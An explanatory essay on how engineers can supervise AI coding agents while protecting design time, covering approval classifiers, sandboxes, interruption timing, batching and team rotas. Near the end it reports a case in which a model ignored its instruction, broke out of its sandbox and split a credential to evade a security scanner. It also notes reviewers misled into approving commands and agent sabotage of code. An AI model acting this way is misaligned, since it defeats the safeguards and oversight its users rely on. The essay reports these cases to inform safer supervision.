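Auto mode in Claude Code has a model answer most approval requests in the user's place. Reading and searching files never needs approval, and neither do edits inside the project, which the user can inspect later. A classifier judges everything else, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't bias its decisions.

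The classifier first runs a fast filter that flags anything doubtful, then a slower step that reconsiders only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions by agents its staff were using, and on 52 "overeager" ones, where the agent, trying to help, had gone beyond what the user authorised. With the filter alone, auto mode would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. Adding the second step reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

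That 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 52 also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

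When the classifier blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People with riskier work may have chosen to approve by hand.

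OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines both approaches. It works inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews any request to leave it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, whereas with manual approval it would have stopped 720 times.

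| Tool | Who decides on risky actions | Reported drop in interruptions | Reported errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox | The user | 84% fewer permission prompts | None given |
| Cursor sandbox | The user | 40% fewer stops | None given |
| Claude Code auto mode | A classifier | None given | Misses 17% of real overeager actions; blocks 0.4% of harmless ones |
| Codex Auto-review | A second agent | About 200 times fewer stops for approval | Misses about 10% of synthetic overeager actions |

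OpenAI tested Codex's reviewer on invented cases, and Anthropic used real ones. Invented dangers may be easier to recognise, so the last two rows don't show that Codex's reviewer is better. All these figures come from companies that sell the agents, mostly from watching their own staff.

Both companies warn against relying on automatic approval alone. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says the reviewer judges only requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, so it won't catch an agent wrecking files inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and says it shouldn't replace such review on high-stakes systems.

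Any classifier will miss something, so Anthropic has put most of its engineering effort into containing agents. However, it says many of its most surprising security failures have been in containment.

The engineer could sensibly run the agent in a sandbox with no access to the live billing system, have most requests to leave the sandbox approved automatically, and decide for herself on anything she can't reverse. She would get very few approval requests, but the agent would still stop to ask her to choose between approaches, and she would still have to review its work.

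### Should the agent ask or guess?

Suppose the test-writing agent doesn't know whether a refunded invoice still counts as paid, and could either ask the engineer or guess. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) gives a general way to make this kind of choice, using a program called LookOut. LookOut read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and how bad each mistake would be, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

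Horvitz assigned a value, or utility, to each of four outcomes: the program acts or doesn't, and the user wanted the action or didn't. The expected utility of acting is the average over the two possible wishes, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

Here p is the probability that the user wants the action. The program calculates the same average for not acting and chooses the option with the higher average. The two averages are equal at some threshold value of p, above which the program should act.

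To apply the rule to the agent's question, we can measure everything in minutes of the engineer's time. Let p now be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the time she loses if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting her, including the time she needs to resume her own work. Assuming that her answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose a wrong guess about refunded invoices would take her an hour to find and correct, and she loses six minutes to each interruption. If the agent is 85% sure, the expected loss from guessing is 0.15 × 60 = 9 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 95% sure, the expected loss is three minutes, so it should guess, and the threshold between asking and guessing is 90%.

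The same rule gives very different answers for other questions. If a wrong name for a test file would take her five minutes to fix, the agent should never interrupt her about it, even if its guess is sure to be wrong. If it is choosing how to store prices and a mistake would take 20 hours to undo, it should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure. An agent that followed the rule would ask her about design decisions but not file names, which seems to be what the engineer who complained about juice boxes and cut fingers wanted.

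The three numbers are hard to estimate. Agents can misjudge how sure they should be, and auto mode's misses show how hard it is to infer what a user has agreed to. L depends on parts of the system the agent may not have read. How much an interruption disrupts the engineer depends on what they are doing at that moment, which the agent normally can't find out.

Long and colleagues cite recent work on systems that decide when an agent should ask for a person's attention. Auto mode's rule for returning to the user is much cruder than Horvitz's because it counts blocked actions without weighing the stakes. Three blocked attempts to fetch a harmless web page would interrupt the engineer, but an agent could choose a bad data model without asking if it never triggered the classifier.

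Horvitz also recommended that a program do less when it is unsure, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user pick. The engineer's agent could similarly write every test that doesn't depend on refunded invoices, put the rest under a clearly marked assumption, and list that assumption at the end. This lowers L only if she reads the list, since she can then correct one line instead of hunting for a hidden mistake.

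### Choosing the moment

An agent with a worthwhile question doesn't have to ask it at once. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper that dates from 1999, worked out when a computer should alert its user to a new email and when it should wait. The rule compares two quantities:

net value of an alert = value of telling the user now − expected cost of interrupting

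The first quantity, the loss that the alert prevents, depends on how quickly delay does harm and how long the user would take to check without the alert. The second is an average over what the user might be doing. Horvitz and colleagues proposed to infer what she is doing from her calendar, the time of day, approaching deadlines, the program in use, mouse and keyboard activity, and sounds in the office.

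In the billing example, suppose the test-writing agent is waiting to ask about refunded invoices, and the engineer will check on it in about 20 minutes anyway. An idle agent does little harm, so each minute of waiting is equivalent to losing only 0.1 minutes of her time. Telling her now would therefore save the equivalent of two minutes. The system estimates a 70% chance that she is concentrating on the data model, when an interruption would lose her eight minutes, and a 30% chance that she is between problems, when it would lose her one. The expected loss is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 minutes, which is more than the two minutes saved, so the system should hold the question.

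Two minutes later, she finishes a refund rule and opens her email. The system now estimates a 95% chance that she is between problems, and the expected time lost to an interruption drops to 1.35 minutes. Telling her is still worth 1.8 minutes, so the system should deliver the question.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to a minute of the agent's idle time. If her employer values a minute of the agent's time as much as a minute of hers, telling her at once is worth 20 minutes, and the same system will interrupt her while she is working on the refund rule. The formula doesn't determine which value is right. A company that sees human attention as a bottleneck for agents may well set it too high for anyone who also has design work to do.

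Holding messages also lets the system combine them. Horvitz and colleagues add up the value of all the waiting messages and compare it with the disruption one larger alert would cause. Four questions worth two minutes each would justify an interruption that loses the person seven minutes, although none of them would alone. They warn that the sum may be too high when messages concern the same matter, as two agents' questions about refunds easily could.

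Such a system has to watch the engineer closely and learn how much interruptions disrupt her in particular. *Intelligent Notification Systems* (2017), a survey of this research, describes a study in which interruptions at work badly disrupted some phone users and did not trouble others. It concludes that the models should be personal. It also describes what it regards as the first such tool, which used the user's activity and calendar to predict how disruptive a phone call would be.

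FlowLight took a simpler approach. It showed colleagues when a developer could be interrupted and let them decide whether to wait. This signal might suit agents even better than colleagues, since a paused agent can usually wait. But an agent with a question about a failing live system shouldn't wait for a break in the developer's work, so somebody would still have to decide which questions justify an interruption regardless of the signal.

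None of the coding tools in this section delays a question until the user reaches a breakpoint in their work. The sandboxes and automatic reviewers reduce the number of requests, but the remaining ones still arrive whenever the agent gets stuck.

### Five practices for running several agents

Other tools make each check quicker without changing when it happens. Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot after 14 interviews in which everyone described coordinating and monitoring parallel sessions as a burden. The interviewees had responded with five practices, whose initials spell PILOT.

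- Planning: They broke the work into pieces, chose which piece deserved most attention, and wrote down the relevant files, constraints and criteria for success.
- Isolating: Eleven divided the work so that agents wouldn't touch each other's output. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.
- Logging: Seven kept text files of decisions and results, which they could reread themselves and give to the next session.
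- Observing: Ten arranged their screens so that they could see every session at a glance.
- Triaging: They decided which agent to attend to first, mainly by looking for finished work, questions, errors and unusual delays. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but they were also the signals people missed most.

ParallelPilot supports these practices with three components that run alongside the usual coding tools. A planning screen shows which tasks depend on one another or would change the same file, and proposes which agent should do what and in which order. A logger records each session and summarises it at several levels of detail. A dashboard shows which agents are running, finished or waiting, displays any pending questions, and links directly to each session. An agent's card turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer.

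In the billing system, the planning screen might show the engineer that the refund fix and a tax fix change the same invoice file. She could give both fixes to one agent, one after the other, and avoid a conflict that would have interrupted her later. The logger would help if, after an hour on the data model, she couldn't remember what she had told that agent to do.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

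Sixteen developers and researchers tried ParallelPilot at the company where its makers work. All had run parallel agents before, but 15 considered themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced. Each worked on two small applications, one for dating and one for social shopping. They had 20 minutes per application to complete six tickets, which are short descriptions of a change to make. They used ParallelPilot for one application and an ordinary GitHub Copilot setup for the other, and the order varied.

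| Average result | Ordinary setup | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents in use at the peak | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tracking every agent took mental effort (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Switching sessions disrupted my focus (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed me (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
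| Felt in control (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| My interventions redirected the agent (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Participants completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, and 14 of the 16 finished all six, compared with eight in the ordinary setup. They also ran about one more agent at the peak. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the last two.

The increase in speed is large enough to take seriously, although the experiment can't show which component caused it. Participants had also watched a five-minute video about ParallelPilot and the five practices, which may itself have helped. Six of the eight people who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned to the ordinary setup, for example by asking the assistant which tasks would change the same file. An engineer may therefore get some of the benefit without the tool.

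The reduction in switching is less certain because it comes from participants' ratings rather than a count of switches. Participants knew which version was new, and with more agents running they may have switched just as often. Still, switching plausibly felt easier with a summary and a link already on the dashboard.

The experiment found no clear gain in control, which matters more for the quality of the work. With 16 participants, it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Their comments suggest why any improvement may have been small. The dashboard shows that an agent has stopped or finished, but an engineer needs to know the code to tell whether the agent's approach is right. When asked which setup made output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup.

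Some participants even felt they understood less with ParallelPilot. In the ordinary setup, they had to work out what each agent was doing whenever they came back to it, which refreshed their memory. ParallelPilot let them read a summary instead. One said they ended up "not thinking as hard", and another was less inclined to ask follow-up questions. The engineer might therefore save a minute on each check but later need an hour to learn what her agents changed.

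Clearer signals may not lead to better judgement either. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that an agent had sabotaged their code. Even when a monitor warned them explicitly, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### More time for design or more agents?

A tool that makes supervision easier lets its user either do other work or supervise more agents. Many of the people Long and colleagues interviewed had already chosen more agents. They started parallel sessions because they had nothing to do while one agent ran, and one said he wanted to keep both the agents and himself busy. ParallelPilot makes it easier to run several agents, and participants expected to supervise four comfortably with it in future, but only two to three without it.

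In the earlier fan-out example, answering two agents back to back left the engineer 28 useful minutes an hour for design. If a dashboard halved the three minutes she spends on each call, she would have about 38 useful minutes with two agents, 31 with three and 24 with four. With four agents, she would therefore have less time for design than she had with two and no dashboard. These figures are illustrative, since the experiment didn't measure how long each call took.

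Automatic approval presents the same choice. Anthropic says that at businesses that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it produce about 25% more pull requests. Keen users may have adopted it first, so it may not have caused the whole difference. If it did, the engineers used at least some of the attention they saved to produce more output, which they or their colleagues then had to review.

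The ParallelPilot experiment can't show whether people would use the tool to protect design time, because participants had no design work of their own. Their goal was to finish tickets, and running another agent was a sensible way to do that. An engineer with a data model to finish might decide differently. To find out, researchers could give people a hard design problem alongside the tickets and measure progress on both.

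Twenty minutes is also too short to test much of what the tool is for. Long and colleagues note that people can remember what a few agents are doing for that long, so the experiment may underestimate how hard it is to recover the context after a real absence. Participants didn't have to review code systematically or merge it, which would take much of the engineer's time and show whether the work on the extra tickets was any good. The fastest participants finished all six tickets before time ran out, which may have hidden some of the tool's benefit. The problems that worried participants might take weeks to appear, for example when the engineer has to change a refund rule in code that she knows only from summaries.

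## How can a working day or a team separate supervision from design?

An engineer can protect her design time without any new tool by deciding in advance when she will attend to her agents. She can finish the design before an agent starts, check on agents only at set times, limit how many she runs, or take turns with colleagues at answering them. Several people who work in these ways have written about it, but each account describes one person's experience, and none includes measurements of design time. The closest measurements come from experiments on email and phone notifications.

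### Design first, then an unattended run

In an unattended run, nobody watches the agent or answers it until the run ends. Suppose the engineer works on the data model from nine to eleven with no agent running, and decides that each invoice line will point to a dated record of the catalogue price. She then spends half an hour writing a specification that covers what the agent should build, which cases the tests must include, which files the agent must leave alone, and how she will judge the result.

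The specification also has to cover questions she hasn't foreseen, such as a refund in a second currency. She tells the agent to choose whichever option is easiest to reverse, carry on, and list the assumption at the top of its report. She gives it the test data and credentials it needs, starts it before lunch, and reads the report at a time she has already chosen.

Writing the specification can also expose gaps in the design. When she tries to state how a partial refund refers to an invoice line, she may realize, while the problem is still fresh in her mind, that she hasn't decided.

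Mitchell Hashimoto, a software engineer who co-founded HashiCorp, has described one way to separate supervision from design in a working day. He started agents at the end of the day, when his energy ran out, a habit Willison (2026) highlighted in February. The next morning, he reviewed the results of agents that had sorted reported problems overnight. He chose the issues an agent would almost certainly solve well and had agents work on them in the background, one at a time, while he thought deeply about something else. He turned off the agents' desktop notifications so that he could decide when to interact with them.

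Hashimoto chose the tasks by hand, and only after he was confident about what agents could do. His account is therefore weak evidence about leaving an agent alone with a task of uncertain difficulty.

### Review periods between design blocks

With fixed review periods, an engineer does design work while her agents run and checks on them only at set times. For example, she starts two agents just before nine, turns off their notifications and works on the data model until eleven. She then reviews one agent's work, gives that agent its next task, and does the same for the other. Before the next design block, she reads the note she left herself about where to resume.

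If she gives the agents 12-minute tasks, each finishes at 9:12 and sits idle for the other 108 minutes. With 90-minute tasks, each sits idle for only 30 minutes.

Suppose review takes a quarter as long as the run, as in the earlier example of three minutes for every 12. Two 90-minute runs then need about 45 minutes of review, and the whole cycle takes two hours and 45 minutes. She gets almost two hours of uninterrupted design time, and the agents do 180 minutes of work. If she had answered them every 12 minutes over the same period, they would have done 264 minutes of work, but she would have had only 55 useful minutes for design, or 77 if she had reviewed their work back to back. With the longer runs, she gives up about a third of the agents' output and gets between one and a half times and twice as much design time.

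Short tasks can still make sense on a day when the data model matters most, because she needs only six minutes to review two 12-minute runs.

Sandor Dargo (2026), in *The Prompt-Wait-Evaluate Loop*, describes collecting the tasks that suit AI and handling them in one block, which leaves the rest of his day free for deep work. Part of his argument uses the mistaken 23-minute figure for refocusing, but the practice doesn't depend on it.

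In Strategize Your Career's *Faster AI Is Fragmenting Your Attention*, an engineer describes grouping his reviews by subject. He reviews related changes together, while he has that part of the system in mind, and answers the questions about one project in one sitting. He says that in a month of working this way he made two or three times as many commits as his colleagues, though all his work was on a single project.

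### What experiments on email and phones found

Batching messages has been tested more rigorously than batching agents. Kushlev and Dunn (2015), in *Checking email less frequently reduces stress*, asked 124 adults to spend one week checking email three times a day with alerts off, and another week checking as often as they could with alerts on. Each person served as their own comparison, and the researchers randomised the order of the weeks.

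People checked email about 4.7 times a day in the week when they limited checking and 12.5 times a day in the other week. Their average daily stress was slightly lower in the limited week, at 1.46 compared with 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they reported no difference in stress when they looked back over the whole week. They also felt less distracted by email, but no more productive. Kushlev and Dunn warn that the stress result could be a chance finding because they tested many outcomes. They had also recruited people who sometimes felt overwhelmed by email and could choose when to read it.

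The participants didn't quite keep to three checks. UBC Psychology's *Checking your email less can help reduce stress* quotes Kushlev as saying that people find it hard to resist the temptation to check. An engineer with two agents running may find it even harder, since there is always something new to look at.

In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) used an app to control when 237 people in India received phone notifications. For two weeks, each person received them as usual, every hour, three times a day, or never. They could still open any app to look for messages.

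| Average daily rating (1 to 7) | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt interrupted by notifications | 2.86 | 2.39 | 2.32 | 2.07 |
| Found it easy to concentrate | 4.55 | 4.86 | 5.18 | 4.83 |
| Felt productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94 | 4.50 |
| Felt stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42 | 2.94 |
| Felt anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17 |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62 | 3.47 |

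Receiving notifications in three batches a day improved concentration and self-rated productivity and reduced stress. Hourly batches had no clear benefit except that people felt less interrupted. Average concentration and productivity with hourly batches were between those for three batches a day and usual delivery, so there may have been a small effect that the study couldn't detect. People who received no notifications were more anxious than those who received them as usual. The results exclude 108 participants who completed fewer than three quarters of the surveys.

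This suggests that the engineer may do better with a few review periods a day than with one every hour, and that she should know when the next one is. If she turns off every alert without setting a time to check, she could spend all morning wondering about her agents.

An important limit of the comparison is that an agent she leaves alone may keep working on a mistake. In the email experiment, people received about 16 messages a day in both weeks, and an unread message stayed the same until they opened it.

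### A cap on agents running at once

The engineer limits how much work she starts by capping the number of agents. Once she reaches the cap, she starts another agent only after reviewing the work of one that has finished. If the cap is two and both agents are busy or waiting for review, she works on the data model.

The right number of agents depends on how much time she has for review. Suppose she has two design blocks a day, each followed by 45 minutes of review. In those 90 minutes she can review six hours of agent work, or four 90-minute tasks, which is what two agents produce in a day. A third agent would produce two more tasks a day, and after a week she would have ten finished changes she hadn't read. A cap should therefore count unreviewed work as well as running agents.

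Adam Tornhill, in *Compressed Cognition*, limits himself to one long-running maintenance task and one task he focuses on. He finds agentic coding so intense that he needs a break after a couple of hours, because with agents he makes decisions in one session that used to be spread over days. Erick Matsen, a computational biologist, says in Fred Hutch's *The human experience of coding with an agent* that when he tried running many agents at once, he ended the day "frazzled with a lot of bad code".

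Pawel Jozefiak (2026), in *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, describes months of working without a cap, with more than 50 threads open on some days. He produced more than ever and enjoyed it, but by the end of each week the many small decisions had left him too tired even for a strategy game. He mostly stayed out of the agents' work while it was under way, but he still had to test and approve the results.

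The engineer at *Strategize Your Career* disagrees with capping agents, because he sees running several at once as their biggest advantage. He instead limits the queue of finished work and handles one item at a time. In practice, this is close to Tornhill's position, since both keep a person from having to think about two things at once. They differ on whether finished work may pile up. This does no harm if the tasks are independent, but code that waits for a week may no longer fit the rest of the billing system.

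A cap on the number of agents works best together with longer tasks or review periods, because even one agent on 12-minute tasks interrupts the engineer four times an hour.

### A rota for agents' calls

A team can also take turns supervising. One engineer answers every agent for a day or a week while the others design with notifications off. Each task comes with a short note on its purpose, its limits and what counts as done. The engineer on duty approves actions, restarts stalled runs and does a first review. She saves design questions for the colleague who set the task and hands over a list of open items at the end of her turn.

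One model for separating supervision from design comes from Google's site reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running and face a steady stream of alerts and requests. *Dealing with Interrupts*, a chapter of their book, recommends "polarizing time", so that people know when they arrive at work whether the day is for projects or for interruptions. Ideally, each period lasts a week, though a day or half a day may be more practical. The chapter says an engineer on call for a week shouldn't be expected to make progress on a project. If there are too many requests for one person, it recommends assigning a second person instead of spreading the requests across the team. None of the practitioners quoted here works this way.

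The chapter argues that interruptions don't disrupt someone whose only task is to handle them. It estimates that a person loses a couple of hours of productive work to a 20-minute interruption, but gives no measurement to support this.

*Interrupt Reduction Projects* (Beyer, Tobin and Fong-Jones, 2016) reports that many Google teams began by handing requests to each member in turn, so people neither made progress on their projects nor answered in time. The team that runs Google's Bigtable database later had two people share the requests, then gave them all to one of them. That person could usually resolve everything, which freed the other for small projects to reduce future requests.

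One such project was a web form that directed customers to existing instructions. The team had talked about it for two years and built it in about two weeks. New requests then fell by roughly half, from more than 30 a week to more than 15. The form seems to have caused that drop, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the rota itself, although the rota gave somebody time to build the form. On a team with agents, the second person could fix the test database that keeps failing to start.

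Suppose five engineers each run one agent, on 12-minute tasks with three-minute calls. As in the earlier example, each engineer has 40 useful design minutes an hour, so the team has 200. If one engineer takes the calls from all five agents, the other four have 60 minutes each, or 240 in total. If each engineer runs two agents with evenly spaced calls, the team has only 100 useful minutes. If two engineers take the calls from all ten agents instead, the other three have 180 minutes in total.

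The smaller team can easily lose its gain. The person on duty has no slack, and she didn't set most of the tasks. If each call takes her four minutes instead of three, she can keep only four agents busy. If she has to ask a colleague about eight of the 20 calls in an hour, and each question takes that colleague three minutes to answer and two more to resume work, the team loses the 40 minutes it had gained. Many calls will also require a choice between approaches, which she may be unable to make for a colleague.

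An informal rota can also leave one overworked person doing all the supervision. tianpan.co's *The On-Call Rotation Your Agent Platform Forgot to Staff* (2026) describes a team of four whose agent answers questions for 200 employees a day. The engineer who founded the project replied to every message herself, including late at night, until she was promoted and stopped checking after six. Nobody had formally replaced her. The account names no company and may be a composite, but the problem is plausible wherever supervision is nobody's official job.

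### What a wrong turn costs

The obvious objection to all these arrangements is that people discover mistakes later. Suppose an agent misreads the refund rules five minutes into its task. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that the engineer notices the mistake when she next looks and that reviewing the wasted work takes a quarter as long as producing it did.

| Schedule | Agent work wasted | Time spent reviewing wasted work | Delay before she notices |
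|---|---|---|---|
| 12-minute task, reviewed when it ends | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 12-minute task, reviewed after a two-hour block | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | 115 minutes |
| 90-minute task, with one look at minute 15 | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 90-minute task, reviewed after a two-hour block | 85 minutes | 21 minutes | 115 minutes |
| Eight-hour overnight run | 475 minutes | 119 minutes | 475 minutes or more |

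Delaying review wastes little work if the agent has already stopped. The 12-minute task loses seven minutes of agent work whether she reviews it at once or at eleven o'clock, although the finished fix arrives later if she waits. The loss grows with the time the agent spends building on its mistake, so long tasks reduce idle time but waste more work when the agent makes a mistake.

The review times could be too high, because she might spot the error in the first file and throw the rest away unread. They could also be far too low if she misses the error.

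One early check greatly reduces the loss. In a 90-minute run, checking at minute 15 saves about 19 minutes of review if the agent has gone wrong by then. If the check takes one minute and she needs two more to return to the data model, it is worthwhile when the chance of an early mistake that she would recognise is above about 16%. If she instead starts the agent at 8:45 and checks it at 9:00, before she begins to design, she has no design work to resume, and the threshold falls to about 5%.

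She should also avoid putting tasks that depend on each other in the same block. If the second agent is writing tests from the first one's refund code and that code is wrong, she will have to throw away both runs.

### Large changes and lost understanding

A 90-minute run can change more files than the engineer can keep in mind. Tornhill advises keeping each task small enough that the reviewer can keep all of it in mind, which conflicts with giving agents long tasks. The engineer can partly reconcile the two by asking for a series of small changes, each with its own tests, and stopping at the first one that is wrong. This makes the review easier to do in pieces, but she has just as much to read.

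In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, a member of the Claude Code team reports that writing code rarely slows the team down any more, and that verification, code review and security are now the bottlenecks. Longer agent runs don't remove these bottlenecks, so they help only if the engineer starts no more of them than she has time to review.

Tornhill also argues that developers should rely on automatic checks for details and accept that they can't know every line. That seems reasonable for updating old libraries, but it is riskier for refund code, because the engineer's data model has to fit how refunds behave and the tests may share the agent's mistake.

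She can limit the loss of understanding by choosing what to delegate. If the run only touches the layout of refund emails, she needs to know little about it. If it changes how the system stores tax rates, she should read that change carefully before her next design block. Matsen similarly stays present when he plans a major feature or restructures code with an agent, and does something mundane while the agent works only when the task is well defined.

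Under a rota, the engineer on duty learns about the tax change, but the designers may not. A written handover helps only if the designers read it. Knowledge can also go unshared when engineers each supervise their own agents. At Rootly, most engineers had built their own way of running several agents, with their own instruction files, and the company found the same patterns implemented in slightly different ways across the code. One person reviewing everybody's agents might notice such differences sooner.

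### Actions that nobody can undo

If an agent takes an irreversible action at 9:20, a review at eleven o'clock comes too late. The engineer has to block such actions before the run starts by keeping the agent in a sandbox, with a copy of the data and no access to the live billing system. A capable agent may still find a way around these limits.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this happening with an internal model built to work alone for long periods. During a test, the model was told to post results only to Slack. Contributors to the public project it was working on were instructed to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their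 own entries.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while its program was running, so the scanner never checked the whole credential. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so approving actions one at a time would not reliably have stopped the workaround.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It then trained the model to retain its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were low in severity. It restored limited access and has since been adjusting the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

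This model was unusually persistent, and the company assessed its own remedy. But the model had a clear instruction and didn't follow it, which shows that a good specification is not a safeguard. An unattended run needs a monitor other than the engineer that can stop it, and she has to accept that its alerts may interrupt her design block.

### Which tasks need a person present?

The arrangements suit different kinds of work, and one team could use all of them in a week.

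| Arrangement | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specification, then an unattended run | Building a settled design that tests can check | Work with open design questions |
| Fixed review periods | Independent bug fixes, routine tests, small prototypes | Faults that are affecting customers |
| A cap on agents | Code that needs careful reading, such as refunds and tax | Large batches of routine edits that tests can check |
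| A rota | Frequent, similar calls with a written procedure | Choices that depend on one person's design |

Some work needs the engineer to watch the agent throughout. If customers are being charged twice, the agent's next finding may change what she wants it to do, and each minute matters. She should also watch the first few runs of an unfamiliar kind of task, because she can't yet judge how often the agent will go wrong.

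An agent may be no help while a developer is still working out the data model. Dargo suggests that the cycle of prompting and waiting can keep developers from doing their best thinking when they are designing an architecture or tracing a subtle bug. When he notices his thinking getting worse with each prompt, he closes the assistant and types the code himself.

Many tasks can be divided between design time and supervision time. Once the engineer has settled the data model, an agent can write the code to convert thousands of existing invoices to it and test that code overnight on a copy of the database. She can check the totals in a review period the next day. When the conversion runs on the live system, she should watch it, with a tested backup ready and no design work scheduled that morning.
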